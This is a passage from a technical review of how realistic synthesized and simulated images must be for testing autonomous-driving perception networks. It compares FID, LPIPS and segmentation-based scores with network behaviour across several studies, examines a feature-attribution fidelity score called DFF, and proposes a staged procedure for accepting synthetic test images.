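The network fails on 50 images of each kind, and the results agree for 94 percent of the pairs. But only 20 of the 50 real failures, or 40 percent, also occur on the synthesized images, and the other 30 failures on synthesized images are false alarms. A team evaluating a translator should make this table twice, once with the untreated simulator frames and once with the translated ones. A good translator reduces false alarms without losing real failures.

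With only 50 real failures, the true rate of reproduction could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 percent. The team can narrow this range by adding pairs in which the network fails on the real image, but it should estimate the false-alarm rate only from pairs chosen without regard to the outcome. It should also check how many of the failures recur in a second real photograph of the same scene. If only 60 percent do, the synthesized set's 40 percent should be compared with 60 percent rather than 100.

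## Whether realism scores predict network behavior

Teams can measure behavioral agreement directly with matched pairs, but most have few of them, and often none for the rare weather they most want to test. FID needs no matched pairs, so a team could use it instead if a better FID reliably meant that a network behaved more as it does on real images. Two studies from 2024 tested this and seem to disagree. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, found that image scores tracked network behavior inconsistently. Lindström and colleagues found that FID and LPIPS were strong indicators of detection agreement, the two-way comparison of detections on matched pairs.

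### Six translators and two networks

Lambertenghi and Stocco used two image translators to give simulator frames the style of photographs. Pix2pix learns from photographs paired with maps of their content, while CycleGAN learns from two unpaired collections of images. They saved each translator after about 10, 50 and 90 percent of its training, giving six versions of varying quality.

They did this for two tasks. For vehicle detection, they ran the detector YOLOv3 on 1,064 matched pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI. For steering, they ran the network DAVE-2 on 197 pairs from an indoor track for a one-sixteenth-scale model car. They then correlated 13 image scores with each network's error, measured relative to its error on the real photographs.

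Three of the scores describe a whole set of images. FID had a correlation of 0.24 with detection error and 0.64 with steering error. KID had a correlation of 0.54 with both. The Inception Score, an older measure of quality and variety, had a correlation of 0.41 with detection error and 0.14 with steering error.

FID seems to work much better for steering than for detection, but these correlations come from very few data points. Each set of images has one FID and one average error, so six translators provide six points, or seven if the untreated simulator frames count. Lambertenghi and Stocco do not state the number. With six points, the 95 percent interval for FID's correlation with error runs from about −0.71 to 0.88 for detection and from −0.36 to 0.96 for steering, so FID could be an excellent predictor or a useless one for either task.

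Lambertenghi and Stocco's claims of statistical significance have the same problem. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, a correlation must reach 0.81 with six points, or 0.75 with seven. They call the Inception Score's 0.41 significant, but a correlation of that size would need about 24 points. They report 18 set-level coefficients in all, because they also measured each network's confidence and where in the image it focused. Only two of the 18 exceed 0.81, and chance alone would produce about one. Even six overstates the number of independent points, since three of the translators are stages of one training run and the other three are stages of another.

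All 18 coefficients in the published table are positive, although a higher Inception Score should mean better images and therefore smaller errors. Either higher Inception Scores went with larger errors every time, or the table leaves out the signs. If it leaves them out, readers can't tell whether a lower FID went with smaller or larger errors.

The other ten scores apply to single images, so their coefficients are calculated from 1,064 or 197 images and are much more precise. Most of the coefficients are small. The table shows the range of coefficients over the three training stages for some of these scores and for two that Lambertenghi and Stocco designed. A positive coefficient means that images with better scores had smaller errors.

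| Score | Detection, CycleGAN | Detection, pix2pix | Steering, CycleGAN | Steering, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.06 to 0.03 | −0.26 to −0.18 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| PSNR | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Distance between features of a classifier | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Segmentation by a general network | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
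| TSS (new) | −0.09 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| OC-TSS (new) | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44, both translators | |

PSNR is the clearest example of a score whose usefulness in one setting doesn't carry over to another. It was among the best predictors of steering errors on CycleGAN images, but for detection on pix2pix images, those closest to the photographs pixel by pixel had the largest errors. A team that tested PSNR on its steering network and then used it to choose images for its detector could pick the worse ones.

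### A score for one kind of object

The two new scores compare a segmenter's output before and after translation. Lambertenghi and Stocco fine-tuned SegFormer, a segmenter already trained on Cityscapes, on the classes that matter for each task. These were vehicles, road, sky and other surroundings for detection, and road and background for steering. Targeted semantic segmentation (TSS) measures the difference over all of a task's classes. The one-class version, OC-TSS, counts only vehicles for detection and only the road for steering.

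OC-TSS was the only score with a consistent positive correlation with output error for both tasks and all six translators. The coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 for detection and from 0.31 to 0.44 for steering, and averaged 0.38 for each task. These correlations are still modest, since the highest accounts for about a third of the variation in error and the lowest for about 2 percent.

Lambertenghi and Stocco credit task-specific fine-tuning for the improvement, but restricting the score to one class seems to have mattered more. For detection, the general segmenter averaged 0.08 and the fine-tuned one averaged 0.05 over all classes. The average rose to 0.38 only when they scored vehicles alone. This makes sense because a translator that turns a hedge into a wall changes the segmentation without affecting the cars YOLOv3 has to find.

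OC-TSS is essentially a semantic validator that returns a number instead of accepting or rejecting an image. It may therefore predict errors partly by detecting changed labels. If pix2pix erases a car, neither SegFormer nor YOLOv3 detects it. Lambertenghi and Stocco score the network against the labels of the real photograph, so they count the missing detection as an error even though the translated image contains no car. The score is still useful, because a tester would want to discard that image, but the correlation doesn't show that OC-TSS can predict how a network responds to images whose content is intact.

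Vehicle size may also inflate the correlation for detection. A large, close car covers more pixels that the segmenter can mislabel, and the YOLOv3 error measure gives more weight to large missed boxes. Frames full of close cars could therefore have high values on both measures even if the translator translated every car equally well. Dividing both measures by the total vehicle area in the frame would show how much of the correlation remains.

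### One renderer that gradually gets worse

Lindström and colleagues used one renderer, a NeRF called NeuRAD, and one detector, BEVFormer. For each drive in the nuScenes dataset, they computed FID, LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR, along with BEVFormer's detection agreement. All four scores correlated with agreement, FID and LPIPS most closely and with the fewest outliers. They plot these results but give no coefficients, so the results can't be compared numerically with the 0.24 and 0.64 of Lambertenghi and Stocco.

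This study uses each of its 111 drives as a data point, so it has many more points. But a drive provides only about 240 images, far too few for an accurate FID with 2,048 features. Some drives may also be harder for both the renderer and the detector. Dense, fast traffic is difficult to reconstruct, and it produces many small or half-hidden cars that a detector might find in one photograph and miss in a nearly identical one. Both scores would then be worse on busy drives even if image quality had no effect on the detector.

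In their test with sideways shifts, which covered 14 drives, they measured FID as well as the agreement of all three detectors, retrained on images with NeuRAD-like flaws:

| Sideways shift | FID | Agreement, BEVFormer | Agreement, PETR | Agreement, FCOS3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 meters | 52.0 | 77.4 | 71.3 | 61.6 |
| 1 meter | 77.0 | 68.3 | 63.5 | 42.6 |
| 2 meters | 95.7 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 39.7 |

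FID rises and agreement falls at every step for every detector, but the size of the drop in agreement varies by detector and by step. Over the first meter, FID rose by 25 points, and agreement fell by 9 points for BEVFormer and 19 for FCOS3D. Over the second meter, FID rose by another 19 points, and agreement fell by another 9 points for BEVFormer but only 3 for FCOS3D. The curve for FCOS3D could not have been predicted from the one for BEVFormer.

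The move itself probably causes part of the drop in agreement. It also changes the typical layout of the images, which raises FID. Even with a perfect renderer, agreement would probably fall and FID would probably rise, but by less.

### How both results can hold

NeuRAD's images degrade mostly through the same blur and distortion, which grow stronger as the viewpoint moves away from the recorded path, and almost any measure of image difference rises with them. Pix2pix and CycleGAN, by contrast, damage images in different ways. FID adds up all the differences its features register, whether or not they affect the network under test.

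Suppose a fog filter blurs distant cars, and blurs them more as the fog gets thicker. At three strengths it has FIDs of 20, 40 and 60, and a detector's agreement is 90, 80 and 70, so the correlation between FID and agreement is −1. A second filter gives the whole picture a brownish cast that hardly affects the detector, with an FID of 50 and agreement of 88. A third leaves a faint texture that hardly affects the Inception features but changes the detector's output, with an FID of 25 and agreement of 65. Over all five sets of images, the correlation is only −0.14.

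In this example, FID works well for adjusting the first filter but poorly for choosing among the three. The same distinction probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. But the studies also used different networks and measured behavior differently, which could also have contributed, and Lambertenghi and Stocco's set-level results are too uncertain to prove that FID failed at all.

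### Evidence since 2024

Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication in *Data Quality Matters*. They altered 2,126 KITTI photographs in ten ways: five strengths of JPEG compression, three strengths of compression by a neural network, and the rendered copies from both versions of Virtual KITTI. They measured a one-way form of behavioral agreement by running YOLO11m, a detector, and Mask2Former, a segmenter, on every image and scoring the outputs on the altered copies against those on the original photographs, which they took as the truth.

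Of the ten image scores tested, LPIPS was the best predictor of network behavior. It correlated at −0.74 with average precision in detection and −0.87 with the overlap of segmented areas. FID came close, at −0.69 and −0.75, and SSIM correlated at 0.62 with both. (The correlations for LPIPS and FID are negative because lower values mean better images.) The scores predicted the detector's F1 score less well, with LPIPS correlating at only −0.48.

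These correlations are much stronger than those of Lambertenghi and Stocco, partly because of the mix of images. Eight of the ten alterations are compression at increasing strengths, and the strongest JPEG setting shrinks a file about sixtyfold. A score can get a high coefficient just by being worse for heavy compression than for light compression. Steinhauser and colleagues pool all ten alterations, so their coefficients don't show whether LPIPS could be used to choose between two well-made simulations. They also define an altered image as valid only if the network performs exactly as well on it as on the original. None of the alterations met this standard, not even light JPEG compression, so the definition is too strict to be a practical test.

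Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) directly compare generators in *Driving in Corner Case*. They used their own model and two older ones to generate about 36,000 images from the labels of nuScenes scenes, then ran the driving network UniAD on the images. The scores below are for ten denoising steps, the setting they chose for their later experiments.

| Images | FID (lower = better) | LPIPS (lower = better) | UniAD's average precision |
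|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 14.32 | 0.432 | 14.54 |
| DriveArena | 15.65 | 0.353 | 16.36 |
| Geng and colleagues' generator | 12.92 | 0.319 | 18.46 |
| Real photographs | – | – | 37.93 |

FID ranks MagicDrive ahead of DriveArena, but UniAD detected objects better in DriveArena's images. LPIPS ranks the three generators in the same order as UniAD's detection results. This is weak evidence for LPIPS, because with only three generators a random score would match that order one time in six. LPIPS may match because it compares each generated image with the photograph of the same scene, so its score can reflect a car that is missing or in the wrong place. FID compares whole collections of images, so it barely changes if a car moves from one image to another.

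Absolute FID values are even less informative than the ranking. UniAD kept 49 percent of its average precision on the best generator's images, which had an FID of 12.92. BEVFormer, without any retraining, kept 76 percent on NeuRAD's renderings, even though their FID was much worse, at 58.4. Both studies used nuScenes, but the comparison is rough because the networks were different and Lindström and colleagues left out rain and darkness. Still, NeuRAD reconstructs the actual cars in a scene, whereas a generator that starts from labels has to invent their appearance, and this difference may affect detection more than it affects FID.

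Two studies let the network drive, so that each steering command affects the next image. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a 450-meter street in Munich in the CARLA simulator and rendered the camera view with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small colored blobs fitted to real photographs. FID fell from 245.9 with CARLA's own graphics to 37.7 with splatting. The DAVE-2 network completed all three drives on the real street and all three with the splatted images, but it failed all three with CARLA's graphics, about a fifth of the way along.

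FID and behavior improved together, but two sets of images can't show how closely they are related. With the splatted images, 67 percent of the car's recorded positions still lay outside the corridor of the real drives, by an average of about half a meter, and steering was smoother than in reality. Checking only whether the car reached the end would have missed both differences.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car around two indoor tracks. They compared a simulated camera view with mixed reality, which pastes virtual objects into the real camera image. In tests with obstacles, SSIM against the real view was 0.21 for simulation and 0.93 for mixed reality. Most of the other 11 image scores were also considerably better for mixed reality. It was bound to score better because its images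 are largely real photographs.

On the harder layout of the first track, the car completed all five real drives but failed all five with simulated images, whether the car was simulated or real. On the second track, it failed all three real drives but completed all three in simulation. Mixed reality reproduced the real outcome in both cases. Unrealistic images therefore made the car's driving look worse than it was on the first track and better than it was on the second. A poor realism score can give a team reason to suspect that its results may be wrong, but the team can't use the score to correct them because it doesn't show whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

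*Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) notes that FID and the Inception Score also often correlate weakly or inconsistently with a detector's accuracy when synthesized images are used to train it. This result doesn't directly apply to testing, because training on synthesized images can improve a network even if it responds to them differently than to real ones.

### The same images give different results for different networks

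FID can't be a general measure of behavioral agreement, because it is computed only from images and so can't predict differences between networks. On the same NeuRAD renderings, before any retraining, agreement across three detectors ranged from 46.3 for FCOS3D to 76.6 for BEVFormer, while FID has one value for all three. The same limit applies to LPIPS, density and human ratings. More generators and better statistics could settle how well FID predicts the behavior of one particular network, but they would not remove this limit.

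Retraining changes the relationship between realism scores and behavior even for a single network. Lindström and colleagues found that BEVFormer was considerably less sensitive to poor image quality after they retrained it with altered images. An FID limit that was right for one version of a network may therefore be wrong after retraining.

Their experiment with rotated views separates the effect of the images from the effect of the network more clearly. They tested MapTRv2, a network that maps lane dividers, road edges and crossings, on views rendered as if the car had turned on the spot. They trained one version with some ordinary NeuRAD renderings and another with rotated ones as well. They tested both versions on the same images, which came from different places than the training images.

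| Rotation | FID | Average precision, ordinary renderings in training | Average precision, rotated renderings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 54.1 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| 15° | 83.5 | 17.3 | 21.7 |
| 30° | 99.7 | 11.4 | 18.4 |
| 90° | 126.8 | 5.2 | 17.3 |
| 180° | 113.3 | 12.1 | 16.4 |

In the third column, FID appears to predict accuracy very well. Accuracy falls whenever FID rises and recovers at 180 degrees, where FID improves. Accuracy on the 90-degree renderings rose from 5.2 to 17.3 after the network had trained on similar views, so most of the original loss came from something the network could learn to handle, not from missing information in the images. Someone who saw only the FID and third columns would probably miss this and conclude that those renderings were too poor to use.

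The most likely cause is that cars are rarely turned across the road in ordinary driving data. Lindström and colleagues saw no noticeable decline in rendering quality as the angle increased, so the rise in FID probably also reflects the unusual views more than bad rendering. The retrained network may also have learned to cope with flaws specific to rotated renderings, but measuring how much this contributed would require real photographs taken from a turned car. Accuracy on ordinary real images also rose slightly, from 26.6 to 27.5, which would be surprising if the network had only learned to cope with rendering flaws.

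A high FID for images with synthesized fog is therefore as ambiguous as a high OOD score. If FID rises and accuracy falls as the fog gets thicker, the fog may be unrealistic, or it may be realistic but unfamiliar to the network.

### Features from a driving network

One way to make a score more relevant to driving is to replace the Inception network with a network trained on roads. Park, Pahk and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations*, do this with ENet-SAD, which segments lane markings. They compare its attention maps, which show where in an image a layer of the network responds most strongly. At each position *i*, they square the layer's outputs $F_{c,i}$ and add them up over all channels *c*. After enlarging the result to a common size, they turn it into a map:

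$$g_i = \sum_c F_{c,i}^2 \qquad A_i = \frac{e^{g_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}$$

They set the constant *T* to 10, which keeps a few strong responses from dominating the map. They then convert each map to gray values from 0 to 255, count how often each value above 100 occurs, and average these counts over the set. The score is the correlation between the counts for real and synthesized images, where 1 is a perfect match.

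They tried it on CARLA frames of the Korean test track from the group's earlier FID study. At the deepest of the three layers they used, a second set of real photographs scored 0.989, translated frames 0.972, untranslated frames 0.882 and random noise 0.496. Translation therefore closed about 84 percent of the gap between the untranslated frames and the second set of photographs, compared with only 34 percent in the earlier study, which measured FID at the deepest Inception layer. The two scales are too different for an exact comparison, but the lane network is apparently less sensitive than Inception to the remaining differences between translated frames and photographs.

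The choice of layer matters here too. At the shallowest of the three layers, the untranslated frames scored higher than the translated ones, 0.916 against 0.890. Park and colleagues explain that this layer has learned less about lanes. That may be true, but they knew beforehand which set should score higher. A team comparing two unfamiliar fog filters would not know that, so it could not tell which layer's scores to trust.

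Counting gray values also discards their positions. If a network responds strongly to a lane marking on the left of one image and to a patch of glare on the right of another, the two maps can have identical counts. Comparing the maps position by position would catch this, but it requires matched pairs. Park and colleagues tested the score only on roads without vehicles and did not check whether it predicts driving behavior. The score also reflects how ENet-SAD responds, and the network under test may respond differently. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Fidelity* that even the right network may produce matching outputs from different evidence in the two images.

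Researchers can also compare a network's performance on real and synthesized images instead of its features. *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation* (2025) describes a method by Elmquist and colleagues that compares the distributions of a perception network's performance on real and synthesized images with similar content, without needing matched pairs.

### Test the score before relying on it

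A team that wants to use FID or LPIPS for convenience can first check the score on whatever matched pairs it has, by synthesizing several sets of images with each of its generators and measuring both the score and its own network's agreement for each set. It should compute the correlation within each generator separately from the correlation across generators. A score that predicts agreement only within generators can still help the team tune a fog filter, but it can't help the team choose between filters.

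The number of sets matters much more than the number of images in each. A study needs about 17 independent sets to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.64, and about 134 to have the same chance with a correlation of 0.24, although a score that weak would be of little use. Three training stages of one generator should not count as three independent sets.

Predicting agreement for a generator left out of the fit is a stricter test of a realism score than correlation. The team can leave out one generator, fit a line between score and agreement on the others, and use the line to predict agreement for the one it left out. If the prediction is 80 and the measured value is 60, the score can't replace matched pairs for a new generator, even if the correlation is strong. The team should repeat a smaller version of this check whenever it retrains the network.

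If matched pairs of real and generated images are available for every generator, it is simpler to report how closely a network's outputs agree on each pair, alongside the image scores. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents a generator of driving video, reports FID, FVD and LPIPS and also compares YOLO's detections on generated frames with those on the corresponding real video.

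## Checking whether the network relies on the same parts of the image

A network may steer 3 degrees to the left on both images of a matched pair for different reasons. It may follow the lane line in the photograph but a bright edge that the generator left in the sky of the synthesized image. The outputs then agree only by coincidence, and they diverge at the next bend, where the lane line curves but the edge doesn't. Such an artifact can give the tester false confidence if it happens to point the right way or cause a false alarm if it doesn't.

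In 2025 Safaei and colleagues proposed Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), a score for detecting such differences. Their group, led from the University of Warwick, revised the method and tested it more thoroughly in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (November 2026).

DFF checks only whether the network relies on the same evidence in both images, not whether that evidence is sensible. If a network steered by reflections on the car's hood in both images, a good score would be correct, because the synthesized image reproduces a fault the network also shows on the real one.

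### From an image to a map

The method searches for the smallest change to an image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. It treats the places where that change falls as the network's evidence:

1. Run the network on the image *x* and express its output as one number, *s(x)*. For a steering network this is the steering value, and for a segmenter it is the average probability of road or lane line.
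2. Set a target that differs from this number by 0.1.
3. Adjust the pixels in 60 or 80 small steps to bring the output near the target while changing the image as little as possible.
4. From the steps at which the output has moved by at least 0.08, keep the image *x′* that differs least from the original.
5. At each pixel, average the absolute change over the three color channels. Then average these values within each block of a 16 by 16 grid, which gives a map *M* of 256 numbers.
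6. Make a map for each image of the matched pair, and compare the two.

The search in step 3 minimizes

$$(s(x') - s_{\text{target}})^2 + w \cdot \text{mean}|x' - x| + \lambda \, TV(x')$$

The second term penalizes large changes. The third, total variation, penalizes sharp jumps between neighboring pixels. DFF is the mean squared difference between the two maps:

$$\mathrm{DFF} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\left(M_p^{\text{real}} - M_p^{\text{syn}}\right)^2$$

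Despite the word "fidelity", a lower value is better.

DFF depends on both which blocks the network relies on and how much they must change to move its output. Suppose the grid has only four blocks: sky, lane line, roadside and hood. On the photograph, the search changes only the lane line, by 0.04. If it changes only the sky by 0.04 on the synthesized image, DFF is (0.04² + 0.04²)/4 = 0.0008. If it changes only the lane line but needs a change of 0.08 to move the output, DFF is 0.04²/4 = 0.0004. In the second case the network still relies on the lane line, and DFF is above zero only because the output is harder to shift.

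### Grouping the evidence by object

A map shows where the evidence moved, but an engineer repairing a generator also needs to know which objects are involved. The concept version of the score, *C-DFF*, uses a segmenter to assign each block to one of 19 classes, such as road, sky or pole. The importance $c_k$ of class *k* is the average map value over its blocks, or zero if it has none. The score is

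$$\text{C-DFF} = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\left(c_k^{\text{syn}} - c_k^{\text{real}}\right)^2$$

If the road's importance falls from 0.03 to 0.01 and the sky's rises from 0 to 0.02, C-DFF is about 0.00004. The separate differences are more useful than the total here because they show the engineer that the sky needs investigating.

These differences depend on the images and on the segmenter. On the Virtual KITTI 2 renderings, terrain became more important to the steering network. In the November study, which used generated images, terrain became less important on average, as did poles, traffic lights and vegetation. Three of the ten generators had been trained to discourage reliance on terrain and vegetation, which may explain part of the change. Poles and traffic lights cover very few of the 256 blocks, so their values are noisy.

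### Ten generators and three networks

For the November benchmark, the group took 96 matched pairs from three drives in KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. They trained ten diffusion generators to turn a color-coded layout of each scene into an image in the style of Virtual KITTI. They then compared each generated image with the matching KITTI photograph, using the steering network, the road segmenter and the lane-line segmenter, which gave 2,880 cases.

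| Network | Average output agreement (1 = identical) | Correlation of output agreement with DFF (95% interval) | Same correlation on two other drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | −0.07 |
| Drivable road | 0.45 | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.02 |

The correlations are all weak, and the one for steering is positive. If DFF only repeated what output agreement shows, they would be strongly negative, because similar outputs would go with similar maps. The 2025 study also found weak correlations of −0.21, −0.09 and 0.13. LPIPS predicted DFF no better, with correlations of at most 0.22 in magnitude. However, the group computed LPIPS against the Virtual KITTI rendering, not the photograph, so this result doesn't show how DFF relates to photographic realism.

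Weak correlations could mean that DFF detects something the other measures miss, or that it is mostly noise, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with output agreement.

The group also counted cases that looked good even though the network relied on different parts of the image. They ranked each case on apparent quality, which combined SSIM and output agreement, and on mismatch, which was the worse of its DFF and C-DFF ranks. Of the 2,880 cases, 426 (14.8 percent) ranked high on both. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 389 (13.5 percent). The difference is statistically significant but small. A good appearance and similar outputs were almost no indication that a case had a low DFF.

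The phrase "looked good" overstates the quality of these cases. SSIM, like LPIPS, measured similarity to the rendering, and a case can rank high for output agreement despite a poor score. One published lane-line example has an output agreement of only 0.20. The average of 0.32 for steering corresponds to a difference of about 0.23 in the steering value, more than twice the search's target shift. The benchmark therefore contains relatively few cases like those that motivated DFF, in which the outputs are nearly the same and only the evidence differs.

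### A test with a planted cue

To check that DFF responds to a real change in the evidence the network uses, the group added a small patch near the top left corner of the images, with a brightness that encoded a steering value. They then trained two copies of the steering network. For one copy, only the patch predicted the correct answer. For the other, the patch was uninformative, so that copy had to keep using the road. The first copy learned to rely on the patch. Its output had a correlation of 0.99 with the value encoded in the patch and barely changed when the road did.

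On 60 new frames, the group set the patch to encode the original network's answer. The patch-reading and road-reading copies then agreed with the original equally well, at 0.66, so output agreement did not distinguish them. Their DFF maps did differ, with the patch-reading copy's map 2.1 times as far from the original's as the road-reading copy's map was. The patch-reading copy's map also showed 3.5 times as much change on the patch as the patch's area would predict, compared with 0.9 times for the original and 0.7 times for the road-reading copy.

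This is the best evidence for the method, but the map is far from precise. The patch fills 4.9 percent of the frame, so a map confined to it would have scored about 20 times chance. The actual score of 3.5 times chance means that the patch received about 17 percent of the change. The rest fell on parts of the image that this copy had learned to ignore.

Research on adversarial examples offers a likely explanation. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) points out that the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel a picture of a bird doesn't have to be on the bird, because tiny changes across the whole picture can add up to a large effect. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses a diffusion model to turn such changes into ones that people can interpret. DFF's penalty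 on sharp jumps discourages scattered changes but doesn't prevent them.

Part of the map also comes from the image itself, regardless of what the network has learned. When the group replaced all the steering network's weights with random ones, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original maps.

The planted-cue test also compares two networks on the same image, whereas DFF is meant to compare one network on two images. In an earlier trial, the group planted misleading cues in the synthesized images, and DFF did not respond significantly. They attribute this to the simplified search they used to plant the cues, and have not yet repeated the trial with the full search. They also could not build a working version of the two-copy test for the segmenters.

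A bright patch in a known place is easier to find than most flaws in synthesized fog. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The explanation maps they tested could reveal the tag or stripes to someone who knew what to look for, but did not reliably reveal the blur. Some maps also produced false alarms. For a dog-breed classifier, they matched the tag's position about as well when the network did not use the tag (similarity of 0.73 to 0.81) as when it relied on it (0.71 to 0.88). The study did not test DFF's type of search, and the road-reading copy produced no such false alarm. But a fog filter is more likely to leave a blur or a faint texture than a bright square, and DFF has not yet been shown to find flaws of that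 kind.

### A second method often picks different pairs

The group repeated the comparison with gradient maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. They used 60 pairs from two drives on which the generators had not trained. Gradient maps confirmed that output agreement says little about evidence, but they often disagreed with DFF about which pairs had the largest mismatch:

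| Network | Correlation between the distances from the two methods |
|---|---|
| Drivable road | 0.87 |
| Steering | 0.13 |
| Lane lines | 0.11 |

Suppose a team inspects the worst tenth of its pairs, as ranked by one method. If the rankings behave like normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.87 means that about two thirds of those pairs would also be in the other method's worst tenth. At a correlation of 0.13, the overlap would be about 15 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance, so switching methods would change most of the pairs the team inspects.

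The good result for drivable road is less reassuring than it looks, because for that network DFF mainly reflects the total amount of change and not its location. The two methods may agree on how easily the output shifts without agreeing on where the evidence lies. (The weak correlations with output agreement are not a product of this mixture. They barely changed when the group compared only the locations.)

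Random variation in the search explains little of the disagreement. On six photographs, maps from different starting points had rank correlations of 0.82 for steering and over 0.91 for the segmenters. But the two methods measure different things, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that share the same settings and answer the same question. A correlation of 0.13 therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong, but it does mean that a tester can't treat one DFF value for a steering network as a measurement of the evidence the network uses. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues more broadly that stability depends on the combination of network and method, so a check on one network doesn't apply to another.

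Five drives from one dataset are also a narrow basis for conclusions about roads in general. None of the pairs compares synthesized fog with real fog.

### Training on the score brought no gain

If DFF measures a real flaw in generated images, training a generator to lower it might produce better test images. The 2025 study reported small improvements from adjusting a generator's settings to lower DFF. In November, the group retrained ten generators, one only to reproduce the renderings and nine also to improve output agreement, DFF or C-DFF. None of the nine had a significantly better DFF or C-DFF than the first.

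This failure doesn't show that the score is wrong, because the training used a shortened search and 96 pairs are too few to rule out a modest gain. The three generators trained for the steering network also produced badly damaged images, whichever of the three measures they were trained to improve. One of them still had the lowest average C-DFF of all ten generators for lane lines, so a team that chose a generator by this score alone could pick one that produces badly damaged images.

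### Confirm a suspected difference by editing the images

The group recommends using DFF to find pairs that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a simulation is safe. This is practical because a map takes about one second per image and network. They also suggest that a high score can be a reason to block simulation evidence. That seems too strong for steering and lane lines, given how little the two methods agree.

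A low score is weak evidence as well, partly because DFF has no natural scale. *C-DFF* sets its limits at the 90th or 95th percentile of scores from earlier real and synthesized pairs, so 90 or 95 percent of those pairs pass however bad the generator is. Using the score between two real photographs of the same scene as a baseline would be more informative.

A more direct way to test whether the network relies on an object is to change that object and run the network again. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) checked their maps by shifting parts of the image sideways. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the rest had much less effect.

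Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, test six driving networks by making realistic edits to real frames. They erase a pedestrian, or darken the frame to resemble night, and measure how far the planned path moves. Erasing the pedestrian moved the path further than darkening did in only 4 to 23 percent of the 246 scenes, depending on the network. An ordinary benchmark could give a high score to a network that keeps its distance from pedestrians only because it always plans short paths, but this test would reveal that flaw.

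A tester can apply the same edits to both images of a matched pair. For the network in the opening example, the results might look like this:

| Edit | Change in steering on the photograph | Change in steering on the synthesized image |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the lane line | 4.0° | 0.5° |
| Replace the sky | 0.2° | 3.1° |
| Repaint a patch of empty road | 0.2° | 0.3° |

The first two rows show that the network relies on the lane line in one image and on the sky in the other. The last row is a check that the editing itself has little effect. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check and found that repainting empty road had 5 to 17 percent of the effect of erasing a pedestrian. They also used a separate detector to confirm that most of the erased pedestrians were gone.

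Tests on networks with random outputs need to be repeated. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and ranked them by how far each erasure moved the planned path. Across three runs with different random seeds, only 40 percent of the top three objects stayed in the top three.

Edits can show that a network uses different evidence in the two images, but not how often this leads to a wrong test result. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a little relevant data from small robot cars. The driving network whose maps changed least between simulation and a physical track also drove furthest on that track. However, the comparison covers only a few networks, and their training differed in ways that could have improved both the maps and the driving.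 A stronger test would take many image pairs with matching outputs, sort them by how differently the network responds to the edits, and check whether the outputs diverge more often in the following frames when those responses differ more.

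## Setting a rule for accepting images and reporting it

A team with 10,000 synthesized fog frames can't show every frame to several people, and it may have matching real photographs for only 50 of them. A practical rule is therefore to use the measures that need little effort on every frame and the more demanding ones on samples.

### The order of the checks

| Step | Purpose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
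| 1. FID or KID, compared with its floor | Drop the clearly worse generators | A few thousand images per set, but no labels |
| 2. Semantic validator | Reject frames in which the road or objects have changed | A segmenter that still works in the new weather |
| 3. OOD scores | Reject frames unlike real fog, and sort the rest by how new they are to the network | An autoencoder for each set of photographs |
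| 4. Human labels and ratings on a sample | Measure the errors of steps 2 and 3, and adjust their thresholds | A few hundred frames, with three to five people per frame |
| 5. Matched pairs | Check that the network behaves as it does on real images | Real photographs of the same scenes |

The first step should keep two or three generators, because the network may not behave most realistically on images from the one with the lowest FID. Steps 2 and 3 are both necessary. Riccio and Tonella point out that validators based on the training distribution do not check whether an image has kept its label, while a semantic validator can accept a frame with the right road and an implausible sky. The sample in step 4 has to include rejected frames, or the team won't learn what the screen is removing.

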